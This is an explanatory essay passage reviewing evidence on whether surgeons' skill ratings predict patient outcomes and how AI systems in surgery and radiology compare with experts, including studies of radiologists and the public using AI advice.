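Skill ratings predict less when the operation is easier. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) compared 20 surgeons' skill ratings for gastric bypass with their patients' complication rates after sleeve gastrectomy, an easier operation that also shrinks the stomach but leaves the intestine alone. Complication rates were 5.7 percent for the top quarter of surgeons, 6.4 percent for the middle half and 5.5 percent for the bottom quarter.

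Bypass ratings might measure the wrong skill, so *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) used peer ratings of 25 surgeons on videos of the sleeve operation itself. These ratings did not predict overall complication rates either, but the top-rated quarter's patients needed another operation less often (0.24 percent against 0.92) and had less bleeding (0.85 percent against 1.27). Serious complications were very rare for every surgeon, so there was little difference between surgeons for a rating to predict.

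In Illinois, by contrast, surgeons' skill ratings for colectomy, a bowel operation, correlated with complication rates across all the operations they performed. Those operations included colectomies, so the correlation might not hold for the other operations alone. It is still hard to say whether a skill rating for one operation will predict results for another.

The link also weakens with time. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* lists a follow-up of 3,631 gastric bypass patients that found no benefit from higher skill after a year. The surgeons were the same 20 from Michigan whose ratings had predicted early complications well. Patients of the top-rated surgeons had lost 67.2 percent of their excess weight, compared with 68.5 percent for patients of the bottom-rated surgeons. High blood pressure and sleep apnoea cleared up about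 equally often in both groups. Diabetes cleared up more often among patients of the bottom-rated surgeons (78.8 percent, compared with 72.8 percent).

A plausible explanation is that a clumsy gastric bypass changes the digestive system in much the same way as a skillful one, if the patient heals. Skill ratings would then predict complications but not weight loss, which is the purpose of the operation.

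Cancer surgery may be different, because a surgeon who leaves cancer behind can shorten a patient's life. The American College of Surgeons' *Colon cancer surgery performed by highly skilled surgeons improves long-term survival* (2020) reports on 609 patients in Illinois. Five years after surgery, 79 percent of highly skilled surgeons' patients were alive, compared with 55 percent for medium-skilled surgeons and 60 percent for low-skilled ones. If skill caused the difference, the medium group should have done better than the low group. The study covered only 15 surgeons, and the five most skilled also had more than twice as many cases as the others, so the data can't support the headline's claim that highly skilled surgery improves survival.

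### How much skill explains

In the Illinois study, surgeons with higher skill ratings tended to have fewer complications after colectomy (correlation −0.54). The ratings accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in complication rates. Because the study had only 17 surgeons, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8, by a standard approximation.

The 26 percent refers to differences between surgeons, not between patients. Surgeons' complication rates averaged 18 percent with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Whether an individual patient has a complication varies far more, because the answer is either yes or no. The share of that variation which skill ratings explain is roughly

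0.26 × 0.032² / (0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2 percent. A skill rating therefore says very little about what will happen to one patient. Yet choosing a surgeon from the top quarter rather than the bottom would, if skill is the cause, spare about five patients in every hundred a complication. Both figures describe the same data, and the second matters more to a hospital that is deciding whether to train its surgeons.

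One can also estimate how well a simulator score would predict complications. If it does so only by predicting performance in the operating room, the two correlations multiply:

0.717 × 0.54 ≈ 0.39.

The simulator score would then explain about 15 percent of the variation in surgeons' complication rates, compared with about half of the variation in operating performance. This is only a rough estimate, because the correlations come from different surgeons and different operations. But it shows how quickly predictive validity can fall over two steps, even when the correlation at each step is fairly strong.

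### What else differs between surgeons

None of the video studies randomly assigned patients to surgeons, so something that goes along with skill, such as practice, could explain part of the link. In the 2019 study by Varban and colleagues, the top quarter of surgeons did 224 sleeve gastrectomies a year and the bottom quarter did 73. Practice may improve a surgeon's dexterity, but busy surgeons also tend to have experienced teams and settled routines. The two groups also differed in technique, with 83 percent of surgeons in the top quarter reinforcing the staple line and none in the bottom quarter doing so. A surgeon could adopt that technique without becoming more dexterous.

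Patients' outcomes also depend on the hospital. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*, a study of British registry data, found fewer serious complications at hospitals that did more weight-loss operations, but could not determine whether expertise, technique or aftercare was responsible. *Safety culture and complications after bariatric surgery* describes a survey of staff at 22 hospitals in Michigan, where Birkmeyer's surgeons worked. Complication rates tended to be highest where nurses thought teamwork and coordination were poor. If skilled surgeons tend to work at well-run hospitals, some of the apparent link between their skill ratings and their patients' outcomes will be due to their colleagues' work.

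Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing operations by the same surgeon. Woods and colleagues include a study of 46 prostate removals by one surgeon, in which better-rated operations went with better recovery of bladder control. Differences between surgeons or hospitals cannot explain that result. However, a patient with difficult anatomy may make the surgeon look clumsy and also recover badly. Birkmeyer and colleagues largely avoided the second problem by rating one video per surgeon and then looking at results for thousands of other patients. Both studies found a link between skill ratings and outcomes, which is reassuring because their designs have opposite weaknesses.

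In *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos*, an AI system rated how skilfully surgeons drove a needle through tissue. When the researchers counted every video clip separately, the odds that a patient regained bladder control within three months were 1.31 times as high after needle driving that the system rated as skilful. However, several clips came from each operation, so they were not independent evidence. When the researchers combined the clips from each operation, the odds ratio rose to 1.89 but was no longer statistically significant.

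A high score on one step may also reflect a surgeon's general ability. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* reports ratings for each major step of an operation that removes part of a kidney. Some ratings correlated with outcomes that the step should barely affect. For example, surgeons who were rated higher at freeing the kidney from neighbouring organs were more likely to remove the whole tumour. The researchers suggest that a good score on that step is simply a sign of a good surgeon. If so, the score can predict outcomes among humans even if the step itself matters little, and a robot that excelled at only that step might produce no better results.

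There is some evidence that technical skill itself affects outcomes. In the Illinois study, skill ratings explained about 20 percent of the variation between surgeons in problems that poor technique can cause, such as bleeding and wounds that reopen, but only 3 percent in problems less connected to technique, such as pneumonia and heart attacks. Seventeen surgeons are too few for us to be confident that the two figures really differ, but we would expect this pattern if better technique prevents harm. Together with the randomised evidence that training reduces errors, it makes a real effect likely, especially in difficult operations, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

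### When a complication becomes a death

A surgeon's technique can prevent a complication, but once one occurs, survival often depends on other people. A nurse has to notice that the patient is getting worse, a doctor has to work out why, and an operating room or intensive care bed has to be available. If any of these is missing, the patient may die, an outcome known as failure to rescue.

*Variation in Hospital Mortality Associated with Inpatient Surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2009) ranked American hospitals by death rate, using records of 84,730 operations. In the fifth of hospitals with the highest death rates, 6.9 percent of patients died, compared with 3.5 percent in the fifth with the lowest. Major complications were almost equally common in the two groups, at 18.2 and 16.2 percent. But after a major complication, 21.4 percent of patients died in the highest-mortality group,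 compared with 12.5 percent in the lowest-mortality group.

Multiplying these rates gives the share of all patients who had a major complication and then died:

worst hospitals: 0.182 × 0.214 ≈ 3.9 percent

best hospitals: 0.162 × 0.125 ≈ 2.0 percent.

If the worst hospitals had matched the best only in their complication rate, the share of all their patients who had a complication and died would have fallen to about 3.5 percent. Matching the best hospitals only in their treatment of complications would have lowered it further, to about 2.3 percent. A test of surgeons' technical skill would therefore miss most of the difference between the worst and best hospitals.

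Rescue may also have contributed to the differences that Birkmeyer and colleagues found. The lowest-rated surgeons had 2.8 times the complication rate of the highest-rated, but about five times the death rate. That is about 1.8 deaths per 100 complications for the lowest-rated surgeons and 1.0 for the highest-rated. The lowest-rated surgeons' patients may have had more severe complications, or their hospitals may have been worse at treating them. The difference may also be due to chance, because deaths were rare. The highest-rated surgeons' death rate, 0.05 percent, would mean about five deaths even among all 10,343 patients.

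### Communication and leadership

Surgeons also need what researchers call non-technical skills, such as leading a team, noticing when a plan is going wrong and making sure everybody knows what is happening. Norton, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of surgical non-technical skills on clinical outcomes*, found 21 studies that measured or trained these skills in real operating rooms and also recorded patient outcomes.

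Nine of the 11 observational studies linked better non-technical skills to significantly better outcomes, but only three of the ten studies that introduced team training found a significant improvement. No study found that better non-technical skills made outcomes significantly worse. Research on technical skill has a similar gap, with many positive correlations but few trials in which training clearly helped patients. In both cases, the correlations may exaggerate the effect of skill because good teams work in good hospitals, or the training may change behaviour too little, or the studies may be too small to detect its benefits.

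Norton and colleagues conclude that the link between surgeons' technical skill scores and patients' outcomes is significant and that training deserves support. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. A hospital that selected surgeons only by their technical ratings would ignore other skills that may affect whether patients recover.

### Robots that operate on their own

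Autonomous robots can already match or beat surgeons on some measures of technique. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of bowel together. *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) compared it with expert surgeons who used either hand-held instruments or a robot they controlled. On artificial bowel, STAR's stitches were more accurate and consistent than the surgeons'. The researchers then used STAR on living pigs, observed them for a week, and again found its stitching more consistent.

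This is a superhuman score for one part of an operation. People still had to decide that surgery was necessary, reach the bowel, prepare the two ends and choose among the stitching plans that STAR proposed. The researchers also measured some things that matter more directly to patients, including how much pressure the join could withstand before leaking. But STAR operated on only four pigs. If one join in twenty leaked, four operations would show no leaks about 81 percent of the time (0.95^4), so the experiment could not show whether neater stitches lead to fewer leaks in practice.

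A newer system, SRT-H (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), carries out a longer sequence of steps, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery in gallbladder surgery. One AI model monitors the operation and issues instructions in ordinary language, and a second turns them into movements. If an instrument misses its target, the first model can issue a correction, such as moving the arm left. The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders without human help, though it was slower than an expert surgeon.

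SRT-H can correct its own mistakes, as an expert can, so its eight successes in a row are more informative than 17 separate step scores would be. Eight is still a small sample, because a robot that failed 31 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05).

The 17 steps also end before the surgeon cuts the gallbladder away from the liver, the stage that Seymour and colleagues scored. The experiment used organs outside the body, which do not bleed or move with breathing. It also could not test what happens if a clip slips two days later, when the patient's survival may depend on a nurse noticing a fever.

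## What beating radiologists on a set of images shows

It is far easier to give an AI system and a radiologist the same images than to give a robot and a surgeon the same patient. Radiology therefore has many more direct comparisons between AI and experts than surgery does, and some of the best-known claims that AI outperforms doctors are based on them.

### How a reader study works

Researchers seldom test on cases in the proportions seen in practice. If 6 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a set containing 100 cancers needs nearly 17,000 mammograms, and every radiologist on the panel would have to read them all. Most researchers therefore add diseased cases, which they call enrichment. They can avoid enrichment by running the AI on stored images that radiologists have already judged. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) did this with more than a million mammography examinations in *Retrospective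 evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*.

The researchers also need a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. A biopsy is the best standard for cancer, but doctors only biopsy people with a suspicious finding. For everyone else, researchers have to wait to see whether cancer appears. For many findings on chest X-rays, the standard is the opinion of other radiologists, sometimes after a panel has settled its disagreements. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* includes an example of a collapsed lung that the panel and the AI model found but the individual readers missed. A better scan, such as a CT, can also help. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, chose emergency patients who had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray.

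The radiologists on the panel then read each case, often without the patient's history, earlier scans or a colleague to consult, all of which they normally have at work. Their scores also depend on the scoring rule. A reader who flags the breast with cancer because of a harmless spot gets full credit if the researchers score by breast, but not if they check the location of the mark. Taib, Partridge and colleagues scored an AI system and 1,258 human readers both ways in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025).

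An AI system usually gives each case a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as suspicious. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A recent AI model for prostate MRI reached 0.89 on outside data, according to *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (Hall, 2026).

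The AUC measures only how well a system ranks cases. It stays the same if the disease becomes rarer, or if every score is a little higher at one hospital than at another. But a hospital has to pick one threshold for flagging cases, and both differences affect the results at that threshold.

### CheXNet and pneumonia

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, announced a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images, and compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 others from the same collection. The measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly diseased:

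F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

CheXNet scored 0.435, and the four radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.084, so the model's lead is probably not due to chance alone, but it could be tiny. One radiologist scored 0.442, higher than the model.

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored CheXNet by comparing it with each radiologist in turn and averaging the results. They scored each radiologist the same way, against the other three and CheXNet. They used no laboratory tests, so the scores measure agreement among readers, and CheXNet scored higher because it agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with the other readers. If the radiologists' mistakes are independent, a more accurate reader will also tend to agree more with the rest. But if they all miss the same faint pneumonias, a model that misses them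 too will have a higher score as a result.

The radiologists saw only a frontal image and knew nothing about the patient. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged both limits and noted that up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses need a side view.

Outside critics focused on the collection's labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist and AI researcher, found labelling problems in ChestX-ray14, some significant, according to Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*. HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now* recounts that he also asked whether "pneumonia" in the labels meant an appearance on the image or a doctor's diagnosis of the patient.

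The Health Care Blog's *Separating the Art of Medicine from Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates how uncertain such labels can be. Several people read one X-ray from the collection, and no two listed the same findings. Their most common observations were a nodule at the top of the left lung, over-expanded lungs and an indistinct left heart border. The X-ray's labels were "nodule" and "pneumonia". When Rajpurkar and colleagues graded a version of their model against the extracted labels, its AUC for pneumonia was 0.768, the second lowest of 14 conditions, which could be due to errors in the model or in the labels.

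This criticism applies less to the comparison with radiologists, because the four radiologists gave those 420 images new labels. Bad labels in the training images probably made the model less accurate.

### Google's mammography system

McKinney and colleagues had a firmer reference standard in 2020, because they could check which women were later confirmed to have cancer. They ran Google's system on stored mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women and compared its results with the decisions radiologists had made at the time. In the American data, the system's false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its false-negative rate was 9.4 points lower. In the British data, these rates were 1.2 and 2.7 points lower than those of the first of the two readers. In a separate study, six American radiologists read 500 of the cases, and the system's AUC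 was 0.115 higher than their average. The radiologists could see earlier mammograms and the patient's history where these existed, but the system used only the latest mammogram.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020) that nobody could check the result without the code and a fuller description of the methods. McKinney and colleagues replied with more technical detail, but said that their code depended on Google's internal tools and that they could not freely share the patients' images. The objection was fair, but it did not identify an error in the result.

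Whether AI beat radiologists at mammography in those years depended on the system and the test. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) tested the winners of an open competition. When its threshold was set to match the sensitivity of American radiologists, the best algorithm had a specificity of 66.2 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the radiologists. But the review *Artificial intelligence in breast imaging* cites a system with an AUC of 0.940, compared with 0.810 for radiologists.

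Google has since tested a newer version on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, following the women for 39 months. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 54.1 percent for the system and 43.7 percent for the first reader, with specificities of 94.3 and 95.2 percent respectively. Both sensitivities look poor because the count includes cancers that surfaced up to three years later, some of which nobody could have seen on the original image. The system flagged a quarter of the cancers that emerged between screening rounds. At least in comparison with a single reader, this is much better evidence of superhuman reading than the CheXNet result.

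### From the test set to the screening clinic

Suppose a system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. The table shows its results for 10,000 women in an enriched test set and in a screening programme where 6 in 1,000 have cancer.

| | Half have cancer | 6 in 1,000 have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 5,000 | 60 |
| Women with cancer whom the system flags | 4,500 | 54 |
| Healthy women whom the system flags | 500 | 994 |
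| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 90% | about 5% |

The system is equally good in both columns, but nine in ten of its alarms would be correct in the test set and only about one in twenty in the clinic.

The British study's rates give a more realistic example. Out of every 1,000 women, the first reader would flag about 55, including 7.5 who had or later developed cancer. The system would flag about 65, including 9.3 such cases. It would find nearly two more cancers and raise about nine more false alarms, before a second reader or a consensus conference had reviewed any of the flagged cases. Screening trials are needed to show whether this trade-off helps women.

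Sensitivity and specificity also change with the kind of patient. In the British study, the system had slightly more false alarms than the first reader overall, but among women attending their first screening it would have led to 39.3 percent fewer recalls and found 8.8 percent more cancers. One likely reason is that radiologists reading a woman's first mammogram lose the advantage of comparing it with an earlier one. A test set of only first screenings would have shown the system ahead on both measures.

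A system can also score well by recognising something other than the disease, which researchers call shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a model on images from two hospital systems. About 34 percent of patients at one had pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at the other. Small differences between the images, such as the metal markers that staff place beside the patient, can show where an X-ray was taken, and a model could identify the hospital system more than 99.9 percent of the time. Ranking patients by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia model reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems, but only 0.815 at a third. Signs of treatment can also reveal a disease. One image that Rajpurkar and colleagues used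 to show CheXNet detecting a collapsed lung is of a patient who already had a chest tube, the usual treatment.

Recent systems seem to lose less accuracy at new sites. *RADAR* describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and its partners that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. The model was trained on more than 400,000 scans and their reports, and its average AUC was 0.913 internally and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). Each outside centre covered only 68 to 136 of the findings, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but the drop is small. The result is also encouraging for training on reports, whose errors may matter less when there are so many reports.

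A system's false-alarm rate can change even if its AUC doesn't. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites without influencing care, its scores were distributed differently than before, and the researchers concluded that the threshold needed adjusting. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve and 5.7 percent of them exceed the threshold, the same rate as in the earlier British data. If every woman's score at a new site were 0.3 standard deviations higher, about 10 percent of healthy women's scores would exceed the threshold, but the AUC would be the same.

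### General models on hard cases

Unlike CheXNet and Google's mammography system, which each do one narrow task, the general AI models behind popular chatbots can attempt any image. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave five of these models 50 difficult cases and asked for a single diagnosis for each, giving half marks for partly correct answers. Four radiologists averaged 83 percent, four trainees averaged 45 percent, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30 percent.

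Two radiologists had chosen difficult cases, each with one clear diagnosis that could be made from the image alone. This selection favors experts who have seen the condition before, and the results do not carry over to everyday scans. Datta and colleagues note that o1, an older OpenAI model, had scored 59 percent on a radiology society's Case of the Day questions, which was not significantly different from the experts' score. Its successor, o3, scored 23 percent on RadLE. The harder cases and different question format probably account for most of the drop.

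GPT-5 made some of its errors after identifying the relevant findings. It described over-expanded lungs and flattened diaphragms on one X-ray, then called the image normal. In another case it noticed a raised collarbone, which pointed to a dislocation where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder joint instead. GPT-5 would have received credit in both cases on a test that covered only the individual findings.

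*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), from the same group, soon reported higher scores for Google's new model, 51 percent through its web interface and an average of 57 percent through its programming interface. The claim that it surpassed trainees is doubtful. The original study's breakdown gives trainees 57 percent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays, which would average about 56 percent, not 45. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro was roughly level with the trainees.

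By mid-2026 the group had released a second version with 200 cases and tested 16 models on it. The best model now came close to radiologists on accuracy alone, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But the main score also depends on confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

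Two readers might each diagnose 110 of the 200 cases correctly, always with full confidence. The first is confidently wrong on the other 90 and scores 1,100 − 900 = 200. The second is confidently wrong on 30, admits ignorance on 60, and scores 1,100 − 300 = 800. Their accuracy is the same, but the second is much more useful to a hospital that can pass the uncertain cases to a specialist.

The top model also depended on the measure. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising when to hand a case to a human. Newer models have come out since, and accuracy rose quickly between the two versions, so the remaining gap may already be smaller.

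### From findings to a complete report

A radiologist has to report everything important on the scan, leave out what isn't there and explain to the referring doctor what the findings mean. RADAR comes closer to this than a system for one disease. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) describes a test on 300 patients' scans in which RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, 11 of whom were senior. The three who beat it were all senior. According to the article, a real diagnosis usually also draws on the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results.

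A system that scores very well on each of 146 findings can still make many errors across all of them. If its specificity were 99 percent for each finding and its errors were independent, only 23 percent of healthy patients would get a clean result (0.99^146 ≈ 0.23). Raising the threshold for reporting a finding would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more disease. For a finding with an AUC of 0.913, a specificity of 99 percent would mean a sensitivity of only about 34 percent, if the system's scores for diseased and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. Human readers face the same trade-off, but they can use the reason for the scan to decide which faint signs to take seriously.

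Studies that ask radiologists to judge whole reports test this more directly. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviews 101 studies of AI-written reports. In one large chest X-ray study, reviewers accepted 70.5 percent of the AI's reports and 73.3 percent of the radiologists'. Missed findings were slightly more common in the AI's reports, at 18.5 percent compared with 17.8 percent for the radiologists. Huang and colleagues judged none of the studies they reviewed to be at low risk of bias.

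How KARA-CXR compares with radiologists depends on what counts as an acceptable report. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a test of the system, which was trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports. Seven chest radiologists judged reports by two standards, a looser one that allowed minor revisions and a stricter one that allowed none. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), 88.4 percent of the AI's reports passed the looser standard, similar to the radiologists' own rate, but fewer of the AI's reports passed the stricter one. They were more sensitive to abnormalities that needed follow-up, but less specific. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not think the AI's reports were reliable enough to replace human ones.

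Acceptance rates also differ widely between systems. *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, by the radiology company Harrison.ai, cites a 2026 comparison of four systems on 212 chest X-rays. Radiologists accepted up to 75.5 percent of the reports from the company's own model and between 16 and 57 percent of those from the other three. So radiologists accept chest X-ray reports from the best current systems about as often as they accept each other's, if a radiologist can make small corrections. That is a much stronger result than a high AUC for pneumonia, but chest X-rays are among the simpler scans, and reviewers who accept a report may not know whether it is correct.

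## Experiments with people assisted by a system that outscores them

An AI system's reading of a scan ordinarily goes to a radiologist, who decides what to report. Neither the system's solo score nor the radiologist's shows how well the radiologist uses that reading. In principle, the pair should do at least as well as its better member, because a person who knew when the system was more reliable could copy it. To measure how well people use the system, researchers randomly assign them, or the cases they work on, to conditions with and without its help. If the researchers also know how the system does alone, they can tell how much of its advantage remains when a person makes the final decision.

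### Radiologists with AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no additional information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with AI predictions and some with both. The predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 model that estimates the probability of each finding from the image alone. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

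CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. Yet showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average accuracy and slowed their reading by about 4 percent. The clinical history, which CheXpert did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent. A formula that optimally combined each radiologist's estimate with CheXpert's would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

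With AI, the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and CheXpert's shrank by 18 percent, so the radiologists did not ignore the predictions. The predictions helped when CheXpert put the probability of a finding close to zero, but did harm when it gave a middling probability. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident, and correct, that nothing was there.

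To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who had the same information. They worked with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Their model of a radiologist's estimate is

log odds with AI = d × log odds without AI + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence).

The strength of the evidence is how much more likely the AI's prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. For an ideal reasoner, d and b would both be 1, and the last term would include only what the prediction added to the reasoner's own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own judgement and 0.26 for the AI's prediction, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

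The advice did harm because radiologists treated the prediction as independent evidence, although CheXpert had used the same image they had. Giving good advice too little weight only wastes some of its benefit. Suppose that a tenth of patients have some finding, that a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40 percent, and that the AI gives 30 percent. Thirty percent is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will take it as a sign of disease. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises from 40 percent to about 50. But the AI's number reflects the same shadow. If the AI usually gives 45 percent for shadows like this one, 30 percent is mild evidence against disease, and the estimate should have fallen.

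Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist made this mistake. The table shows how AI predictions changed the radiologists' average error. Error is the gap between the probability a radiologist stated and the specialists' verdict, which counts as 0 or 100 percent.

| If the radiologist treats the AI as independent evidence, the estimate moves | Share of readings | Actual change in error (points) | Change with ideal use (points) |
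|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| The right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The actual changes almost cancel out when weighted by how often each case occurred, and the average error rises by about 0.2 points. Ideal use of the predictions would have reduced the error by nearly 8 points, from about 22. This is a very pure composition failure, because both partners had useful information and the loss arose when one of them combined it.

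As a remedy, Agarwal and colleagues propose that the AI decide some cases alone and that radiologists decide the rest, seeing its predictions in only a few. For one common finding, they estimate that the most accurate division would leave about half of the cases to the AI. This would save an average of $4.90 per case, when a radiologist's reading costs $10, and lead to fewer serious errors than radiologists make alone. They did not test this arrangement, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew that the AI had already taken the easy cases.

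The radiologists may also have needed more practice with the model. They had seen only fifty examples of its output beforehand, and nobody told them during the experiment which of their readings were right. Months of feedback might teach a radiologist when to defer to the model. The model was also an older one that gave only probabilities, and a system that marked the suspicious area or gave an explanation might be easier to use well.

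### Which radiologists benefit

An average effect near zero can hide people who gain a lot and people who lose a lot. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examines this variation among 140 radiologists from the same experiment, using predictions for 15 findings. With AI, one radiologist's average error rose by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, while another's fell by 1.4. These changes are meaningful because the radiologists' average errors without AI ranged only from about 6 to 14 points. On the broad question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

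A hospital could make use of this variation if it knew in advance who would benefit. But years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict this. The finding about previous use is some evidence against the idea that practice would solve the problem, although using other AI tools is not the same as getting feedback on this one.

Radiologists' accuracy without AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. Yu and colleagues found that weaker readers gained more when skill and benefit were measured on the same patients, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. A radiologist who has an unlucky day with a set of X-rays looks unskilled, and will probably do better on the same X-rays next time, with or without help. Using those X-rays to measure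 both skill and benefit will therefore make weak readers appear to gain the most, even if AI does nothing. Any claim that AI helps the least skilled readers the most needs to be checked by measuring skill and benefit on separate patients.

The accuracy of the AI's prediction did matter. Good predictions helped and bad ones did harm, so the radiologists could not reliably tell them apart. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI.

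Yu and colleagues' averages for groups of radiologists are uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for experienced readers. Both papers' negative results also come from the same experiment, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

Language models can explain their advice and answer questions about it, which might make it easier to use. Goh and colleagues tested this in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A trial of that size could easily miss a moderate benefit.

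*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,298 members of the public in Britain were given written descriptions of everyday medical emergencies and complaints. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had in mind. Three groups each consulted a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

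When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2 percent of the time. On the level of care, they did about as well as the control group. On naming conditions they did worse, since the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. (That implies a success rate of at most 48 percent for the control group, so people with a search engine were also far behind the models.)

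Bean and colleagues also checked whether the models had mentioned a relevant condition during the conversations, which shows where the information was lost.

| A relevant condition appears in (percent) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full description | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| The participant's final answer | below 34.5 | below 34.5 | below 34.5 |

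On average, the score fell by about 26 points because the model was talking to a person instead of reading the full description. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

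At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models had suggested the right answer to many people without making clear that it was right.

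Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours whoever lists more conditions. The participants were also not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or panic.

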